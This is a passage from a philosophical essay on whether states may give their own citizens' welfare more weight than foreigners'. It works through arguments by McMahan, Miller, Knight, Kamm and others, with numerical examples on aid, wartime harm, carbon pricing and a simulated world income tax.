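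Nationalists who appeal to a national character face much the same problem. McMahan grants that the fit between membership and character is somewhat better for nations, because people who grow up in one culture tend to absorb its values. But they also learn to admire those values as they grow up, so their admiration is weak evidence that the values are good. And if the values are good, outsiders have the same reason to favour the people who hold them. A Spaniard who admires honesty has as much reason to favour honest French people as a Frenchman has.

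Feelings of fellowship aren't much better as evidence. McMahan describes experiments in which researchers told people they belonged to a group that overestimates the number of dots on a screen. This was enough to make them favour the group's other members, even if they didn't really belong to it.

He bases duties between compatriots on fair play and gratitude instead. We owe something to the people who cooperate with us and to the nation itself, which gave us our language and many of our values. This account gives little support to duties based on race, since sharing a skin colour isn't a form of cooperation. But churches and trade unions also benefit their members over generations, so gratitude doesn't single out nations. Gratitude is also mainly a reason to look after the nation's institutions and heritage. McMahan thinks it requires us to help individual compatriots only because helping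 them helps the nation to flourish, which falls well short of counting each unit of their welfare more than other people's.

Even family ties justify only limited favouritism. In McMahan's view, a parent may save his own child instead of two strangers' children, but may not kill an innocent child whose organs would save two of his own. He expects the limits on national favouritism to be stricter. The party's law imposes losses on 45 people for the benefit of others, so it would be hard to defend even if party members were as close as a family.

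The philosopher Rachelle Bascara, in *Compatriot partiality and cosmopolitan justice* (2016), agrees with critics such as Paul Gomberg and Simon Keller, who compare favouring compatriots with favouring one's race. She rejects Hurka's comparison with the family. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that a person can keep up only about 150 stable relationships, and a nation has far more members than that. Bascara grants that Filipinos, her own compatriots, share a history of peacefully removing two corrupt presidents. But if two strangers were drowning, one Filipino and one foreign, she thinks this history would give her no reason to save the Filipino rather than the foreigner, and that tossing a coin would be fair.

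However, she defends favouring compatriots in poor countries that an unjust global economy oppresses, on the same grounds used to defend liberation movements and affirmative action. Everyone has reason to pay special attention to oppressed people, so she still has to explain why a Bangladeshi may work against poverty in Bangladesh when she could do more good in another country. She answers that it is better for an oppressed group to free itself than for outsiders to free it, and that its members know its situation from the inside. Her example is Naderev Saño, who pleaded for a climate fund at the 2013 climate talks in Warsaw just after a typhoon devastated his country, the Philippines.

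This is a plausible case for some favouritism, and McMahan makes a similar exception for victims of prejudice. He thinks solidarity among deaf Americans is justified by their shared exclusion, not their deafness. But this justification depends on oppression rather than nationality, so it applies just as well to an oppressed race or class, and it doesn't permit rich nations to favour their own members.

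Bascara's permission is also modest, since it covers favouring compatriots over foreigners who are similarly or slightly more oppressed. If a Filipino's donation would bring 10 units of welfare at home or 11 in a slightly poorer country, she may give it at home. If it would bring 30 units to people abroad in far greater need, Bascara's argument no longer clearly permits her to give at home. Not every citizen of a poor country qualifies as oppressed, either. Bascara accepts that the elites of poor countries often share responsibility for the poverty around them, so her argument gives the Philippine government no reason to count a Manila billionaire's welfare more than a Bangladeshi farmer's.

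### Is nationality morally arbitrary?

Cosmopolitans often argue that nationality, like race, is morally arbitrary. Nobody chooses to be born black or white, or in Mozambique or Switzerland. If it is unfair for people's race to make them worse off, it seems equally unfair for their nationality to do so.

David Miller objects in *Against Global Egalitarianism* (2005) that this argument equivocates between two meanings of "morally arbitrary". The term may mean that people aren't responsible for having a feature, or that the feature shouldn't affect how we treat them. People usually don't choose their nationality, but it doesn't follow that nationality is irrelevant to how we should treat them. People born with a disability didn't choose it either, and almost everyone thinks they should get extra resources. Miller later added that eye colour is normally irrelevant to whether someone should get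 a job, but may matter if the job is to play a blue-eyed character in a film.

Nils Holtug's *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back* (2011) challenges Miller's objection, and Miller concedes that the disability example needn't trouble luck egalitarians, who think that nobody should be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Knight's *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism* (2011) explains why by replacing the claim that unchosen features shouldn't lead to unequal treatment with the claim that they shouldn't lead to unequal levels of advantage. Giving a disabled person extra resources brings her closer to everyone else's level, whereas giving them to someone because he was born Swiss takes him further above it.

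1. Everyone is entitled to equal consideration.
2. Disadvantaging people because of their race or sex denies them equal consideration.
3. What makes this a denial of equal consideration is that people aren't responsible for their race or sex.
4. So nobody should be at a disadvantage because of anything for which they aren't responsible, which usually includes their nationality.

The third step is the controversial one, as Knight himself says. Suppose a government pays smaller pensions to people who joined the opposition party. They chose to join, but the policy is still outrageous. Knight anticipates such cases and answers that a chosen belief may affect people's shares only through what it leads them to do, such as working harder. This gives the right result, but it also means a disadvantage can be wrong even when it depends on something people chose. Lack of choice therefore isn't the only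 thing that can make discrimination wrong, and it may not be what makes racial discrimination wrong. It could still be enough by itself to make discrimination wrong, in which case Knight's conclusion stands.

Choice is a particularly poor way to distinguish nations from parties. People choose their party much more freely than their nationality, so if only choice mattered, discounting the opposition's welfare would be easier to justify than discounting foreigners' welfare. Most people think it is harder to justify.

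Miller is right that calling nationality "arbitrary" can't settle whether it matters. But a racist could also complain that the word equivocates, since the fact that people don't choose their race doesn't show that race is irrelevant. Miller therefore needs a positive reason to think that nationality matters, and he finds one in the relationship between compatriots. Knight replies that cosmopolitans can accept many special obligations, and that the rest are convincing only to someone who already rejects cosmopolitanism. Each accuses the other side of assuming what it has to prove.

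In *Fellow-Citizens, Foreigners, and Statistical Lives*, a Practical Ethics blog post about four miners who died in Wales, Roger Crisp offers a way to test whether a feature matters. He imagines people who simply care more about anyone born on a Tuesday. This attitude seems wrong. Caring more about one's own child is different, which Crisp suggests is because parents and children have deep personal relations. Most fellow citizens have no such relations with each other, so citizenship may be as irrelevant as being born on a Tuesday.

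One reader objected that nearly everybody has fellow citizens who care about them, so a fairer comparison would have seven groups, each favouring people born on its own day of the week. Crisp replied that it would still matter if some groups had much more than others, as some countries do. The seven-group version also suggests that shared institutions could make a feature like day of birth relevant. If people born on Tuesdays had lived for two centuries under their own parliament and paid into their own health service, they would owe one another quite a lot because of those institutions rather than the day they were born.

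### Five grounds and five groups

The most promising reasons for national priority appeal to such ties. The table shows whether each tie connects a group's members to one another but not to outsiders.

| Ground | Nation | Ethnic group | Class | Party | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion by common laws | if it has a state | rarely | no | no | rarely |
| Cooperation | yes | often | sometimes | yes | on defence |
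| History of benefits | often | often | sometimes | often | sometimes |
| Shared identity | mostly | yes | sometimes | often | rarely |
| Assigned responsibility | if it has a state | rarely | no | no | by treaty |

French workers and French employers live under the same laws, so these laws don't connect the workers as a class. An alliance can make its members responsible for defending one another against attack, but that promise doesn't cover every unit of an ally's welfare.

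Cooperation, history and identity cannot single out nations, because too many other groups share them. Thom Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, shows this for Miller's tests of whether a relationship creates special duties. A white supremacist organisation fails the tests, but Brooks argues that the Roman Catholic Church passes and that the philosophy profession arguably does too. He welcomes this result because he wants churches and professions to share the work of helping the world's poor. He still gives nations some priority, though mainly because they are better placed to act in world affairs.

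The result is more awkward for anyone who uses identity to justify a government's weights. If a valuable shared identity lets France count the French more, it is hard to see why a Catholic health minister may not count Catholic patients more. She may give her own money to a Catholic hospital, but she clearly may not favor Catholics when she runs the health service. Miller could answer that her office binds her to all patients in France. That is surely right, but then her office, rather than the identity she shares with them, determines whom she must serve.

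The same grounds also leave out some of the people a nationalist wants to include. Someone who became French last week has hardly any history with the French. And as the cases of the foreign nurse and the emigrant to Canada showed, cooperation and common laws cover some foreigners but not every citizen. Assigned responsibility can cover all citizens wherever they live, but its justification is that assigning people to states benefits everyone.

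### People who belong to several groups

Most people belong to several groups that could claim priority. McMahan points out that one person may be a philosopher, a socialist, a southerner, a vegetarian and a squash player. The weighting formula has only one weight for outsiders, and it isn't obvious how to extend it to several groups.

Suppose a French official gives half weight to people outside her nation and half weight to people outside her church. She could multiply the discounts, or give full weight to anyone who belongs to either group.

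| Person | Multiplying the discounts | Full weight for any shared group |
|---|---|---|
| French, same church | 1 | 1 |
| French, other church | 1/2 | 1 |
| Spanish, same church | 1/2 | 1 |
| Spanish, other church | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If she multiplies, she discounts some of her own compatriots, and a stranger's weight shrinks with each group she adds. With five groups, a person who belongs to none of them has a weight of 1/32. If one shared group is enough for full weight, many foreigners count as much as compatriots. A national utilitarian can't accept either result, and so has to say that nationality is the only membership that affects the weights. None of the ties in the table shows that.

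A government that tried to represent its citizens' loyalties would have a similar problem. For example, a country's citizens might be 60% Catholic and 40% Protestant, and each might give full weight to anyone who shares their nation or church and half weight to everyone else. The average weight would then be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for a foreign Catholic and 0.7 for a foreign Protestant. If the government used these averages, a Protestant refugee would have a weaker claim than a Catholic refugee with the same needs.

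Groups can also contain other groups, so a nurse in Cardiff may be Welsh, British and European. One of Crisp's readers wrote from Vancouver that Canadians share citizenship with people on the other side of the continent but not with people in nearby Seattle, whose culture and economy are much like Vancouver's. He thought this was a good reason to lose interest in the idea of fellow citizens.

Suppose that while Britain was in the European Union, a British official gave half weight to people in other member states and a quarter weight to people outside the Union. A French patient would then have counted twice as much as a Brazilian one. After Britain left, the official would have had to lower the French patient's weight or raise the Brazilian's, although neither patient's illness had changed. The official could reply that Britain's relationship with France had changed because the two countries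 no longer shared a body of law. That reply is reasonable, but it again relies on shared institutions rather than on who people are.

McMahan thinks overlapping loyalties are an advantage. If people saw their nationality as only one part of who they are, they would also favour some people in other countries and be less likely to dehumanise outsiders. Madison hoped for something similar from a large republic with many interests. McMahan admits that solidarity within each group would weaken and that it is uncertain whether most people could live this way. He expects they would be less willing to die or kill for their groups.

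### What a common government can justify

Living under the same laws is the best ground for distinguishing the people of a state from a faction. A state enforces its laws on everyone in its territory, whatever their race, class or party, so everyone there can demand that the state justify those laws to them. This explains what is wrong with the party's law without appealing to the welfare of the whole world. The party can't use the same ground to favour its supporters, because the other 45 citizens live under the laws too.

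However, this ground favours the people a state governs, who aren't the same as the members of the nation. They include foreign residents, and the ground gives no support to a nation without a state, such as the Kurds. A nationalist who wants to include all of his nation's members and nobody else must also appeal to a shared identity or history, but ethnic groups and churches can do the same.

Counting citizens equally also doesn't justify counting foreigners less. A landlord may have to treat all his tenants alike, but that doesn't entitle him to discount the interests of the people next door. Living under common laws gives citizens particular claims on their state, as Blake and Nagel argued, but it doesn't give extra weight to every unit of their welfare.

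Assigned responsibility closes part of this gap. On this view, each state has a general responsibility to look after its own people, and parties have no such responsibility, because people usually do better with a state to protect them and worse if each government runs the state for its own voters. But this argument counts everyone's welfare equally. A nationalist who rejects it hasn't yet explained why a nation may discount foreigners' welfare, even if he can still explain why a party may not discount that of its fellow citizens.

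## How little may outsiders count

Even if a nationalist finds a reason for priority that singles out the nation, he still has to say how large a discount on foreigners' welfare it justifies. A state with an outsider weight of 0.9 would nearly always choose as an impartial state would, while a state with a weight of 0.001 would almost ignore foreigners' welfare. The equal-weight reading of equal standing rules out both. The other readings allow some weight below 1, but to judge whether a particular weight is acceptable, we have to know how a state would act on it.

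### The weight it takes to keep a dollar at home

An extra dollar does more good in a poor country where people each consume $1,500 a year than in a rich one where they each consume $60,000. How much more depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, or η, which measures how quickly a dollar's value falls as people get richer. When η is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters 2026) explains that losing 1% of their consumption then reduces a rich person's welfare and a poor person's welfare by the same amount. When η is above 1, the poor person loses more welfare.

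The weight at which a state would keep a dollar instead of giving it away follows in three steps.

1. An extra dollar at home adds 1/60,000^η units of welfare.
2. An extra dollar abroad adds 1/1,500^η units, which the state multiplies by w.
3. The state keeps the dollar if the first number is larger than the second, which means that w is below (1,500/60,000)^η, or (1/40)^η.

| η | How much more good the dollar does abroad | The state keeps it if w is below |
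|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 0.16 |
| 1 | 40 times | 1/40 |
| 1.4 | 175 times | 1/175 |
| 2 | 1,600 times | 1/1,600 |

Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) put the typical range for η at 1 to 2, and US officials suggested 1.4 in 2023. Waste makes it easier to justify keeping the money at home. If three quarters of each dollar is lost on the way and η is 1, the dollar does only ten times as much good abroad as at home, so any weight on outsiders below 1/10 is enough to justify keeping it.

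These thresholds apply to the first dollar. As the rich country gives more, the gap narrows and each further dollar does less good. With logarithmic utility and no waste, the state should keep giving until its own people consume 1/w times as much as the foreigners. If the two countries have equal populations, this implies the following transfers.

| w | Transfer per citizen | Citizens' consumption | Foreigners' consumption |
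|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29,250 | $30,750 | $30,750 |
| 1/2 | $19,000 | $41,000 | $20,500 |
| 1/10 | $4,091 | $55,909 | $5,591 |
| 1/40 | $0 | $60,000 | $1,500 |

Transfers this large would change how much people work and invest, so nobody should take the larger ones literally. But even a state that gave foreigners a tenth of the weight it gives its own people would have to give away about 7% of its people's consumption, far more than any rich country gives. Defending existing aid budgets therefore requires a weight much lower than one tenth, or a different argument, such as that aid rarely works.

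### The same weight applied to harm

Now suppose that a policy would save one citizen's life and kill nine foreigners, and that all ten have equally good lives ahead of them. With w at 0.1, the policy's value is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 lives, so the state should adopt it. The state would be indifferent if the policy killed ten foreigners and would reject it only if it killed eleven or more.

The weights that justify keeping aid at home do much worse on this test. A state with w just below 1/40 would kill 40 foreigners to save one citizen. If η is 2, the state needs a weight below 1/1,600 to justify keeping its dollar at home, and it would then kill 1,600 foreigners to save one citizen. A nationalist who uses a single multiplier must therefore either give far more aid than he wants to or permit far more killing than he could defend.

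Most people don't think they face this choice, because they believe a state may keep most of its money but owes foreigners full protection from injury. In some of Goodin's legal examples, a state even has stricter duties to foreigners than to its own citizens. McMahan thinks that how far we may favour people depends on what we are doing to everyone else. He allows the most favouritism in giving benefits, less in preventing harm, and least in causing it. For instance, a parent may buy her child an expensive present even if the money would do more good as toys for poorer children. The weighting formula can't represent these differences, because it applies the same w whether we are giving a present or killing someone.

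War is the hardest case. Most just war theorists think that soldiers may sometimes attack a legitimate target even though the attack will also kill civilians, as long as the deaths aren't out of proportion to the good it does. The philosophers Frances Kamm and Thomas Hurka have each argued that soldiers should give their own country's civilians more weight than the enemy's when weighing these deaths. Lefkowitz (2009) disagrees with both in *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants*.

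In Kamm's example, a pilot can achieve the same military result with either of two raids. One would kill 100 civilians from his own country and the other 200 from the enemy's, and Kamm thinks he ought to choose the second. In the formula, this means w for enemy civilians is below 1/2. Lefkowitz gives a more realistic version, in which Free French pilots in the Second World War must choose between bombing a munitions factory in occupied France and one in Germany. The weight would also affect how much danger the pilots should accept. Flying low makes bombing more accurate but is riskier for the pilots, so if German civilians count for less, the pilots may fly higher over Germany than over France.

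Kamm compares the country to someone who may turn a runaway trolley towards a stranger instead of towards herself. Lefkowitz replies that the person on the track would die, whereas a state nearly always survives the loss of 100 citizens. He also points out that the trolley case supports only a permission to spare oneself, while Kamm needs a duty to spare one's own side if the pilot would be wrong to choose the first raid. Finally, he argues that even if we may favour compatriots when we protect people from a danger, it doesn't follow that we may favour them when we cause the danger. This last point wouldn't persuade Kamm, since she doesn't think the distinction between causing harm and giving aid matters in itself. But most people seem to think it does, which gives them a good reason to side with Lefkowitz.

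Kamm also suggests that soldiers should give civilians in neutral countries more weight than civilians in their own. On her view, w would have to be below 1/2 for enemy civilians and above 1 for neutral ones, although both are foreigners. Lefkowitz doubts her argument but thinks a neutral state's right to sovereignty might sometimes support the same conclusion. Either way, the reason has to do with the war rather than with foreigners mattering less.

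Philosophers disagree about how much extra weight a country may give its own people's lives in war. Lucas (2025), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza*, replies to McMahan's argument that the campaign killed too many Palestinian civilians for the number of Israeli lives it saved, even if Israel may give Israeli lives special weight. *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* describes another way to justify killing in war, by arguing that it violates people's rights but that weightier reasons can override those rights. If duties to compatriots are among those reasons, a state could go to war for its own people while admitting that it wrongs the foreigners it kills, without having to pretend that their deaths matter less.

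### A planner who discounts foreigners' welfare

Pollution is a more ordinary way for a state to harm foreigners. In *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, Anthoff and Tol (2007) calculated what social cost of carbon a national government should use if it gives foreigners' welfare a weight of φ, their symbol for the outsider weight. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon emissions.

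They compare four positions that a government could take. In the table, P is the country's population, C is its consumption per person and U(C) is the utility of that consumption. P_i, C_i and U(C_i) are the same quantities for foreign country i.

| Position | What the planner maximises each year |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | P × U(C) |
| Altruism | P × U(C) + φ × the sum of P_i × U(C_i) over all other countries, with φ between 0 and 1 |
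| Good neighbour | P × U(C) − the welfare that the country's own actions cost people abroad |
| Compensation | P × U(C + (R − L)/P), where R is the compensation the country receives and L is what it pays |

The planner then adds up the years, giving later years less weight. Sovereignty is strict national utilitarianism. The planner who pays compensation also cares only about her own people, but a treaty or a court makes her pay for the damage.

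In a later summary under the same title, Anthoff and Tol (2010) explain that an altruist cares about other people in general, while a good neighbour cares about what she does to them. The two arrive at the same carbon price when the altruist's φ is 1, because the price depends only on what an extra tonne of carbon changes. Suppose that tonne lowers a foreigner's welfare from 50 to 49. The altruist's total falls from φ × 50 to φ × 49, a loss of φ. The good neighbour never counted the 50, but she counts the loss of 1 in full. The two would still disagree about famine relief, which the good neighbour has no reason to provide if she didn't cause the famine.

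To express a foreigner's loss in home dollars, the planner multiplies it by φ and by (home consumption/foreign consumption)^η. The model values a death at 200 times the yearly income per person in the region where it happens. At the incomes of 2000, that was about $7.5 million in the United States and $240,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. American incomes were about 31 times as high, so if φ and η are both 1, an American planner multiplies the African figure by 31 and counts the two deaths equally. If φ is 0.1 instead, the African death counts as $750,000, which is still about three times its value when the planner simply adds up dollars.

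The results below are in 1995 dollars per tonne of carbon. For these results, η is 1, the planner discounts future welfare by 1% a year, and the altruist's φ is 0.1.

| Region | Sovereignty | Altruism | Compensation | Good neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 13.35 | 33.76 | 125.27 |
| Western Europe | 1.54 | 11.56 | 32.35 | 101.76 |
| Japan and South Korea | 0.30 | 14.66 | 27.95 | 143.92 |
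| Former Soviet Union | 0.80 | 2.23 | 24.32 | 15.08 |
| South America | 0.23 | 2.86 | 15.11 | 26.59 |
| China | 7.49 | 8.59 | 12.70 | 18.49 |
| South Asia | 1.07 | 1.63 | 17.28 | 6.66 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.57 | 0.92 | 18.85 | 4.02 |
| Small island states | 0.07 | 0.58 | 8.54 | 5.19 |

The American figure is nearly 140 times as high for a good neighbour as for a sovereign planner, although the climate and the damage are the same. The gap is much smaller for China because China would suffer so much damage itself. Anthoff and Tol attribute that damage to China's size, ageing population, precarious water supply and concentration of industry on the coast.

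Adding up every region's damage in dollars, without weighting it by income, gives $15.56. An American planner's figure rises linearly from $0.91 when φ is 0 to $125.27 when φ is 1, and reaches $15.56 when φ is about 0.12. So an American official who uses the unweighted worldwide sum, which may look neutral, reaches the same price as one who gives foreigners' welfare about an eighth of the weight of Americans' welfare. The unweighted sum is the usual method. Zito Guerriero and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the papers on the social cost of carbon from 2020 to 2025 weighted damage by income.

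Anthoff and Tol objected to how the British government and the European Commission weighted climate damage, which was relative to the world's average income. With η at 1, this counts a dollar of climate damage to a western European as about 28 cents, while both bodies counted a dollar of damage from ordinary air pollution in full. That is inconsistent, but it is not an objection to giving everyone's welfare equal weight. Prest and colleagues explain that choosing a reference income is like choosing a unit of measurement, and it can't change the conclusion about a policy as long as the analyst weights all the costs and benefits the same way.

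On the American figures, a liability rule would do more for foreigners than asking the government to care about them a little. An American planner who gives foreigners no weight but has to pay for damage arrives at $33.76, about two and a half times the figure for an altruist with φ at 0.1. But a liability rule would be hard on poor countries. The figure for sub-Saharan Africa is $18.85 under compensation and only $4.02 for a good neighbour, because a poor country that repays a rich victim's losses in dollars gives up much more welfare than it restores.

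The dollar amounts are badly out of date. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $15.56 per tonne of carbon is only a little over $4 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With a newer model, Prest and colleagues report about $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide without income weights. When η is 1.4, weighting by income relative to the United States raises the estimate nearly eightfold, to more than $1,300 if the planner hardly discounts future welfare. In the older tables, the American good neighbour's figure is also about eight times the unweighted sum. The match is partly a coincidence, since the models and the values of η differ. But in both models, a rich country's carbon price depends heavily on how much weight it gives to foreigners.

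### Three changes to the formula

A nationalist could keep some discount on foreigners' welfare and avoid the worst of these results by restricting when it applies. He could use it only to break ties, only above a floor of basic rights, or only for aid and not for harm. Suppose w is 1/10 wherever the discount applies. The table compares the plain formula with these three alternatives in four cases. Each case sets 10 units of citizens' welfare against 30 units of foreigners' welfare, and the foreigners are either comfortable or below the floor.

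| Case | Plain formula | Ties only | Floor | Aid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid for comfortable foreigners | refuse | give | refuse | refuse |
| Aid for foreigners below the floor | refuse | give | give | refuse |
| Harm to comfortable foreigners | allow | forbid | allow | forbid |
| Harm that takes foreigners below the floor | allow | forbid | forbid | forbid |

### A weight that only breaks ties

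A state that uses national priority only to break ties first looks for the policies with the highest total welfare, counting everyone equally. If several policies tie, it picks the one that is best for its own citizens. This is still utilitarian, and global utilitarians could not object to the results, because the state never gives up any total welfare.

The rule isn't quite impartial, though. If one policy puts citizens at 8 and foreigners at 3, and another does the reverse, the state always picks the first, so the rule fails the swap test. A strict advocate of the equal-weight reading would ask the state to toss a coin. The rule satisfies the same-rule reading if every state follows it, and foreigners would find it fairly easy to accept. It fails the minimum-protection reading for the same reason global utilitarianism does.

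Exact ties almost never happen, which is a problem for the nationalist. If a health fund could do 10 units of good at home or 10.01 abroad, it would have to send the money abroad. He could argue that forecasts are rough and treat totals as tied when they are within, say, a quarter of each other, but the state might then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

| Policy | Citizens' gain | Foreigners' gain | Total |
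|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A and B are close enough to tie, so the state prefers B, which is better for its citizens. For the same reason, it prefers C to B. But it prefers A to C, because they are too far apart to tie, so whichever policy it adopts, it prefers another.

### A floor of basic rights

Miller (2008), in *National responsibility and global justice*, describes his global minimum, the protection of basic human rights, as non-comparative, because whether someone's rights are secure doesn't depend on how much other people have. A national utilitarian could include such a minimum by giving full weight to foreigners' welfare below some level. Suppose that level is 5, the weight w on welfare above it is 1/4, and a policy raises a foreigner's welfare from 3 to 7. The first two units count in full and the other two count for a quarter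 each, so the gain is worth 2.5.

This version is still a weighted form of utilitarianism, but it doesn't guarantee anyone the floor. If a policy gives a million citizens a thousandth of a unit each and takes 20 units from one foreigner, it passes by 1,000 to 20, even if she loses the medicine that keeps her alive. The minimum-protection reading requires the floor to be a limit on what the state may do. The state would first rule out policies that push foreigners below the floor or leave them there when it could reasonably help, and then choose the remaining policy with the highest weighted sum. That isn't purely utilitarian, because no amount of welfare for other people can justify an exception.

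A floor can be quite cheap. In the two-country example, raising everyone abroad from $1,500 to $3,000 a year would cost citizens 2.5% of their consumption, or 10% if there were four times as many foreigners as citizens. If the populations were equal, a state with w at 1/10 would already give more than the floor requires, so the floor would change a state's aid policy only if w were below about 1/20.

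The floor alone doesn't satisfy the equal-weight reading, and whether it satisfies the justifiability reading depends on how high it is. In *The bounds of nationalism*, Pogge (1996) argues that priority for compatriots is limited in scope and doesn't justify existing international inequalities. If he is right, someone just above the floor may still have a strong complaint against rich countries. She would also have good reason to object to the case in the third row of the earlier table, where a state may take 30 units of welfare from people like her to give its citizens 10.

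### Full weight for harm

The remaining option is to discount aid but give full weight to harm. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, divides duties to foreigners roughly this way. He thinks duties to help foreigners are comparatively weak when another responsible party has failed them, and he usually ranks these duties below social justice at home. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* offers a possible reason for the division, since a tie limited to certain goods may justify favoring compatriots in providing schools and pensions but not in deciding whom to kill.

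The good neighbour in Anthoff and Tol's model is the extreme version, with a weight of 1 for the damage she causes and 0 for everything else. This position gives the United States the second-highest carbon price in the table, even though it sounds modest. Rich countries affect foreigners in so many ways that giving full weight to the harm they cause could require larger changes than a generous aid budget.

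The state should work out each person's overall gain or loss before it applies the weights. Suppose a dam affects only a group of farmers across the border. Each farmer loses 10 units from a flooded field and gains 20 from a protected farmhouse. If the state gave full weight to the loss and quarter weight to the gain, it would value the dam at −10 + 5 = −5 per farmer and reject a project that makes every farmer better off.

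Anyone who discounts aid to outsiders but not harm to them also has to decide what counts as harm. If France has let Spain use the water from a French reservoir for a century and then closes the gates, the Spanish will say that France has harmed them, and the French may say that they have only stopped giving aid. If w for aid is 1/4, the loss counts four times as much on the Spanish description as on the French one. Choosing between the descriptions requires an account of what the Spanish were entitled to, because their loss of welfare is the same on both.

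For this reason the result isn't utilitarian in the usual sense. Two policies can leave everyone with the same welfare and still get different scores because the state caused a loss in one case and failed to prevent it in the other. The result also protects foreigners less than the common view does. If killing one foreigner would save two citizens, full weight gives 2 − 1 = +1, so the state should kill her. Most people would forbid this, just as they would forbid killing one citizen to save two others. A state that owes foreigners full protection from injury has to respect their rights as well as count their losses.

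If a state discounts outsiders' interests only when giving aid, it satisfies the same-rule reading but violates the equal-weight reading whenever it decides whom to help. It satisfies the minimum-protection reading only if the minimum is freedom from injury. A starving foreigner whom the state has never harmed is not guaranteed food, and she could reasonably reject a rule that lets every rich country leave her to a government that can't feed her.

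Adding a floor would answer her complaint. The state would then respect foreigners' rights, give full weight to any other harm it did them, and help those below the floor. It would discount only benefits to foreigners above the floor. Most people who favour some national priority probably believe something close to this. The view satisfies the minimum-protection and same-rule readings, and it has a fair chance of satisfying the justifiability reading if the floor is high enough.

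How low the remaining weight may go is then much less worrying. If the French health service pays for knee operations in France while Swiss patients wait, the Swiss can hardly say that France treats them as lesser people, even if it gives them a weight of only one hundredth. A weight of 0 would still be hard to defend, as the cyclone warning case showed.

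## The weights that governments and citizens actually use

Hardly any governments state how much weight they give foreigners' welfare relative to their own people's, but economists can infer it from aid budgets, tariffs and regulations, and pollsters can ask citizens how they would treat foreigners. These estimates can't show which weight is right, because even a weight that every government used might be wrong. But the argument that national priority serves everyone depends on factual claims, such as that states can look after their own people, and evidence can count against those claims.

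### A world income tax

In *Why World Redistribution Fails*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002) simulated two ways of reducing inequality across 118 countries with about 93% of the world's people. In one, each country taxes its own residents and shares the money among them. In the other, a single tax covers everybody, so money can cross borders.

Under both taxes, everyone pays the same percentage of their earnings and gets the same cash grant. A higher rate pays for a larger grant but makes people work less, so the best rate balances these two effects. Each government picks the rate that maximises a sum of its people's utilities in which gains to the worse off count extra. The world tax maximises the same kind of sum for everyone in the world.

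The best world tax takes 62% of earnings and gives every person $3,112 a year. The best national taxes differ widely from one another.

| Country | National tax rate | National grant per person | Transfer per person under the world tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36% | $10,373 | pays $16,432 |
| Peru | 40% | $876 | receives $2,384 |
| India | 47% | $182 | receives $2,666 |
| Ethiopia | 50% | $42 | receives $2,671 |

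The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone consumes the same amount, to 1, where one person consumes everything. With no taxes, the world's coefficient is 0.695. It falls only to 0.689 if every country adopts its own best tax, but to 0.25 under the world tax. National taxes do so little because differences between countries' average incomes account for at least three quarters of world inequality, and no country can tax the world's richest people and give the money to the world's poorest.

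This is strong evidence against leaving each state to look after its own poor. Even without corruption or incompetence, the Ethiopian government in the simulation chooses the best tax it can, takes half of what its people earn, and still has only $42 a year for each of them. Goodin thought a division of labour has gone wrong when a state has too few resources for the people assigned to it, and on these figures Ethiopia has far too few.

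The world tax would also cut average consumption in the United States by nearly half and leave people in the richest 25 countries worse off on average. Hours of work would fall by more than half worldwide, and 27% of Ethiopians would stop working. Even so, the consumption of the world's median person would rise from about $1,600 to $6,200, after adjusting for prices. By the model's measure, average welfare in the world would rise from roughly that of a typical Filipino to that of a typical Czech.

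The model is too limited to serve as a blueprint for policy. It covers a single period, so it leaves out what such transfers would do to investment and growth. A defender of national priority could say that a good state helps its people mainly by keeping order, running schools and letting the economy grow, and that cash grants are a small part of its job. The simulation doesn't test that claim or Wiens's worry that foreign money makes rulers less dependent on their citizens.

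However, rich countries can't be sending so little abroad just because high taxes discourage work, which is the reason economists usually give for governments limiting redistribution. Kopczuk and colleagues included this effect in their model and assumed that people respond to taxes about as strongly as the evidence allows. The best policy still involved enormous transfers between countries.

### The weight implied by American aid

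In 1998, the United States gave $33 per American in official aid, or 0.10% of national income. This was the lowest share among 21 donor countries, which together gave 0.24% of their combined national income.

Americans may have given little foreign aid because they cared little about foreigners, or because they expected the money to be wasted or stolen. Both explanations were in the news when Kopczuk and colleagues were writing. In May 2002, the singer Bono toured Africa with Paul O'Neill, the US Treasury Secretary. Bono wanted rich countries to give more, while O'Neill argued that waste and corruption had kept much of the aid from reducing poverty.

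The size of the aid budget can't tell us which explanation is correct, for the following reason.

1. The model gives the social value of an extra dollar of public money in each country. Call it H in the United States and A in the country that might get aid.
2. If a share s of the dollar reaches the people it is meant for, and the American government gives their welfare a weight of w, then it values the dollar abroad at w × s × A.
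3. A government that is satisfied with its aid budget must value the last dollar equally in both places, so H = w × s × A.
4. Therefore w × s = H/A, with an adjustment for the lower cost of living in poor countries.

The calculation gives only the product w × s, so the weight w that it implies depends on how much aid one thinks gets through. The product averages 0.16 for the people of other countries. It is about 0.08 for Poles, 0.0035 for Indians and 0.0005, or 1/2,000, for Ethiopians.

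| Share of aid that reaches people | Implied weight on Indians | Implied weight on Ethiopians |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0035 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.35 | 0.05 |

To defend the aid budget while giving Ethiopians full weight, an American official would have to believe that only one dollar in 2,000 reaches them. That factual claim is very implausible. Some aid programmes waste most of their money, but it is hard to believe that nobody could find a vaccine programme that wastes less than 99.95% of it. So waste alone probably can't explain the budget.

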